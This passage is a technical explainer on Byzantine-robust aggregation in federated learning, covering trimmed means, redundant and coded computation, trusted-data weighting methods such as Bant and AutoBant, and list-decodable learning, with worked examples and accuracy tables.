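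The trimmed mean reaches this bound exactly. As in the earlier proof for f̂ = f, its output is highest when all f Byzantine values lie above the honest ones. The server then discards the f̂ lowest honest values and keeps the lowest n − 2f̂ of the rest. Let L be the mean of the f̂ lowest honest values and U the mean of the other n − f − f̂. The output is at most U, so its error is at most f̂(U − L)/(n − f). The honest variance is at least f̂(n − f − f̂)(U − L)²/(n − f)². The squared error divided by the variance is therefore at most f̂/(n − f − f̂). The same argument covers Byzantine values below the honest ones.

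If f̂ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. When two Byzantine clients both send very large values, a trimmed mean with f̂ = 1 removes only one of those values and keeps the other, however large it is. The paper constructs a case in which too low an f̂ makes the training loss grow without limit, for any starting point and any constant learning rate. Mixing has the same weakness. With f̂ = 0, it replaces each of the five example gradients with the average of all five, −0.4, and no rule can recover the honest mean from five copies of −0.4.

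The two kinds of mistake had very different effects on accuracy in the paper's CIFAR-10 runs with 4 Byzantine clients among 16. The table gives the trimmed mean's accuracy in per cent.

| f̂ | Very different class mixtures | Similar class mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Guessing f one too low loses 43 points on the heterogeneous data and 50 on the similar data, while guessing it three too high loses 11 and 2. If f is thought to be between 2 and 4, the server should therefore use 4. Evidence that lowers the upper limit of this range offers the best chance of a smaller gap.

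### Redundant computation

The impossibility argument assumes that only client 5 can compute its gradient. Redundant computation removes this assumption by giving the same data to several clients. Suppose the five clients with gradients 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 share their datasets so that three clients compute each dataset's gradient. If one client is Byzantine, at least two of the three results for every dataset are correct, so a majority vote gives the correct value. The server recovers all five gradients, including the 1, and outputs their mean, 0.2.

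This differs from both candidates for the honest mean, 0 and 0.25, because the server now averages over all five datasets, including the one that the Byzantine client originally held. The vote checks only the computation, so if client 5 had invented its dataset, the other clients would still confirm the gradient. The method therefore suits a company that distributes its own data over many machines much better than a group of hospitals, which may not be allowed to exchange records.

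A majority vote against f Byzantine clients needs 2f + 1 copies of every computation. DRACO (2018) recovers the exact average this way. DETOX (2019) votes within small groups and then applies a robust rule to the winning results. Honest clients must use the same mini-batch and produce identical results, or the vote has no clear winner.

Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, settle for an approximate answer with fewer copies. The server splits the data into M subsets and gives r of them to each device. Device i sends one combined vector,

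$$g_i=\sum_{k\,\text{held by}\,i}\frac{1}{d_k}\nabla f_k(w),$$

where f_k is the loss on subset k and d_k is the number of devices that hold it. The weights ensure that every subset counts once in the sum over all devices. The server then applies an ordinary robust rule, which works better than usual because devices with overlapping data send similar vectors.

In their main test, 100 devices fit a linear model to 1,000 examples, with one example per subset. Without redundancy, each device holds 10 examples. With r = 40, every example is on about four devices, so each device does four times the work. If the examples' gradients have variance v and the server allocates them at random, the average of r of them has an expected squared distance from the overall average of about

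$$\frac{v}{r}\Big(1-\frac{r}{M}\Big).$$

The variance among honest vectors is 0.099v for r = 10 and 0.024v for r = 40, so four times the work reduces it to about a quarter. With 10% of the devices Byzantine, the training loss was almost the same as without an attack. For exact recovery in this setting, Li and colleagues give a minimum of r = 110, which means 11 copies of each example, one more than the number of Byzantine devices. At least one copy then goes to an honest device, so the server can detect any false result, but it must do more computation itself to find the correct one. A majority vote alone would need 21 copies.

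The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Their convergence theorem applies to a trimmed mean facing 20% Byzantine devices only if each device holds more than 62.5% of all the data. At 10% Byzantine devices the requirement is still a third of the data, whereas r = 40 gives each device 4%.

Coded aggregation also reached a lower loss than a "clairvoyant" baseline, which averages only the honest gradients. The baseline ran without redundancy, so it lost the Byzantine devices' examples in each round, while the coded method kept most of them through the copies. The lower loss therefore doesn't mean that coded aggregation found the honest mean more accurately than the baseline did. A matched baseline would average the honest devices' coded vectors.

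On MNIST, Li and colleagues compared the methods when each subset contained only one digit. The coordinate-wise median did worse than the undefended mean without redundancy, but did best of all the methods when used with coded gradients. This improvement required ten times the computation, because each device held ten of the 100 subsets. All the experiments used sign-flipping attacks, and subtler attacks could reduce the advantage.

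### A small trusted dataset

With a few trusted examples, the server can judge a client's gradient by its effect, without relying on agreement among clients. This removes two assumptions of the impossibility argument, that the server knows nothing beyond the messages and that all clients start out equally credible. Such methods can work even when most clients are Byzantine.

In the method Bant is named after, the server computes a trial loss on its own examples. For each client, it measures how much the trial loss would fall after a step along that client's gradient. Clients whose gradients would raise the trial loss get no influence in that round, and the others get weights proportional to the reduction. The server also smooths the weights over rounds, so that an honest client doesn't lose its influence because of one noisy mini-batch.

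For example, let the trial loss be ½w², with w = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. A gradient g then lowers the trial loss by 0.1g − 0.005g². Before smoothing, the gradients 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 get weights of about 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30, and −6 gets zero. The weighted average is 1.019, slightly above the honest mean of 1.0 because the larger honest gradients get more weight.

The result would be the same with a hundred Byzantine clients that all sent −6. However, the trusted data must resemble the honest clients' data. If the server's examples come from a hospital for adults, a gradient from a children's hospital may raise the trial loss and get no weight. The convergence bound of Molodtsov and colleagues accounts for this with a heterogeneity term of 3δ₁, where δ₁ limits how far an honest client's gradient can lie from the overall one. Unlike κG² for a trimmed mean, this term does not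 shrink when there are few or no Byzantine clients. A second term shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of trusted examples.

In the ECG tests, the trusted dataset consisted of 100 recordings from a public collection outside the five hospitals. The table gives F1 scores for atrial fibrillation. SimBant is a variant that compares the predictions of each client's updated model with those of the server's model. The inner-product attack uses a factor of 0.5.

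| Method | No attack | Random gradients, 3 of 5 Byzantine | Inner product, 4 of 5 Byzantine | "A little is enough", 2 of 5 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, no defence | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Centred clipping | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SimBant | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The last column is the fairest comparison because most clients there are honest. Mixing raises centred clipping's score from 0.15 to 0.59, and the trusted data raise it further. In the previous two columns, most clients are Byzantine, so the methods without trusted data can have no guarantee.

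The experiments don't include a run with the omniscient rule. With four of the five hospitals Byzantine, that rule would train on a single hospital's records, so part of Bant's drop from 0.83 to 0.68 could come from the missing data. Bant's guarantee also doesn't cover these experiments, because it requires a convex trial loss and they use deep networks.

Bant adds a modest amount of computation. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a round without an attack took about 12% longer with Bant than with Adam, a difference hardly larger than the variation between rounds. Centred clipping with mixing took 66% longer than Adam. Bant's extra computation grows with the number of clients, because the server must evaluate the trial loss once for each client.

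Semi-verified mean estimation uses trusted data more sparingly. Liu and colleagues study it for gradients with an arbitrary number of Byzantine clients, and their server uses its own trusted data only where the clients disagree. The server first removes the most suspicious vectors and finds the directions in which the rest vary most. It estimates the gradient's components in those directions from the trusted data and takes the other components from the clients' average. For example, if most of the vectors are near (−5, 1, 1) and the honest ones are near (1, 1, 1), the server uses its own estimate for the first coordinate and the clients' average for the other two.

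The advantage is that the server has to estimate only a few numbers from a small dataset. With 20% honest clients, the theorem requires slightly more than 40 directions, even if the model has 10,000 parameters. The bound on the squared error from N trusted examples is about 123σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of one example's gradient in any single direction. If the server used the trusted data alone, the squared error could be 10,000σ²/N.

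The other part of the bound grows with the number of parameters d unless the number of clients is at least of order d divided by the honest share, or about 50,000 clients in this example. With only 100 clients, the bound on the squared error from the client average is about 330 times as high as with 50,000. The method also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the attacker doesn't know the trusted examples. It estimates the population gradient, so measuring its distance from the honest mean would test it against a target it was not designed for.

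### Learned weights

The omniscient rule is a weighted sum that gives each honest client weight 1/(n − f) and the others zero, so a server could try to learn these weights. Molodtsov and colleagues do this in a second method, AutoBant, which chooses non-negative weights that sum to 1 and minimise the trial loss after the step. Since the omniscient weights are among the options, an exact search makes this loss no higher than it would be under the omniscient rule. This is why the sampling noise in AutoBant's guarantee shrinks in proportion to the number of honest clients, as it does for the honest mean.

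A low trial loss doesn't require the honest mean, though. AutoBant starts with equal weights and repeatedly multiplies each client's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the agreement between its gradient and the trial gradient. Suppose that in the running example the factor for a gradient g is e^g. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, we get the following:

| Search steps | Weight of 0.8 | Weight of each 1.0 | Weight of 1.2 | Weight of −6 | Output |
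|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.203 | 0.247 | 0.302 | 0.0002 | 1.018 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.964 | almost 0 | 1.193 |

After one step, the weights are close to the omniscient ones, 0.25 for each honest client and zero for the Byzantine one. Further steps shift almost all the weight to the client with the largest gradient. This happens because the trial loss is nearly linear in the weights for small learning rates, and a linear function of the weights is smallest when one client has all the weight. The server would then no longer average out the sampling noise.

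A cap on the weights prevents this. If no client's weight may exceed 1/(n − f), the best weights for a linear trial loss are exactly 1/(n − f) for the n − f clients that agree most with the trial gradient. In the example these are the four honest clients, and the output is 1.0. A Byzantine client can still receive weight, but only by sending a gradient that lowers the trial loss. If it sends 1.5, for example, it displaces the honest client that sent 0.8 and raises the output to 1.175. The cap also brings back the need to know f.

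AutoBant's results were less consistent than Bant's. When three of the five hospitals flipped labels, its F1 score was 0.28 and Bant's was 0.78. It also scored lower than Bant under random gradients and "a little is enough", which Molodtsov and colleagues attribute to the multiplicative updates, which never set a Byzantine client's weight to exactly zero. An inexact search also adds the term 4δ/γ to the error bound in *Trial and Trust*, where δ is the search error and γ is the learning rate, so a smaller learning rate requires a more accurate search.

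FedLAW, the method of Parsa and colleagues mentioned earlier, instead optimises the weights together with the model.

### Returning several models

If most clients are Byzantine and the server has no trusted data, it can return a list of candidate answers instead of one, an approach called list-decodable learning. For the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 with two Byzantine clients, no single output is close to both possible honest means, but the list {0, 1} contains the right one if the honest clients agree. Liu and colleagues note that when a fraction α of the clients is honest, a known method produces a list whose length is of order 1/α. For vectors with bounded variance, at least one entry is guaranteed to lie within a distance of order 1/√α of the true mean. With 20% honest clients, the list has on the order of five entries. *LiD-FL* (2025) applies list-decodable learning to federated learning and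 returns a list of models.

Someone must still choose a model from the list. They can do this with a small trusted dataset, because choosing among five candidates takes far fewer examples than estimating a gradient with thousands of components. Without trusted data, each hospital could test the models on its own patients and keep the one that works best. For a fair comparison with the omniscient rule, an experimenter should score the model selected by one of these methods, since picking the best model by test accuracy would again use information the server doesn't have.
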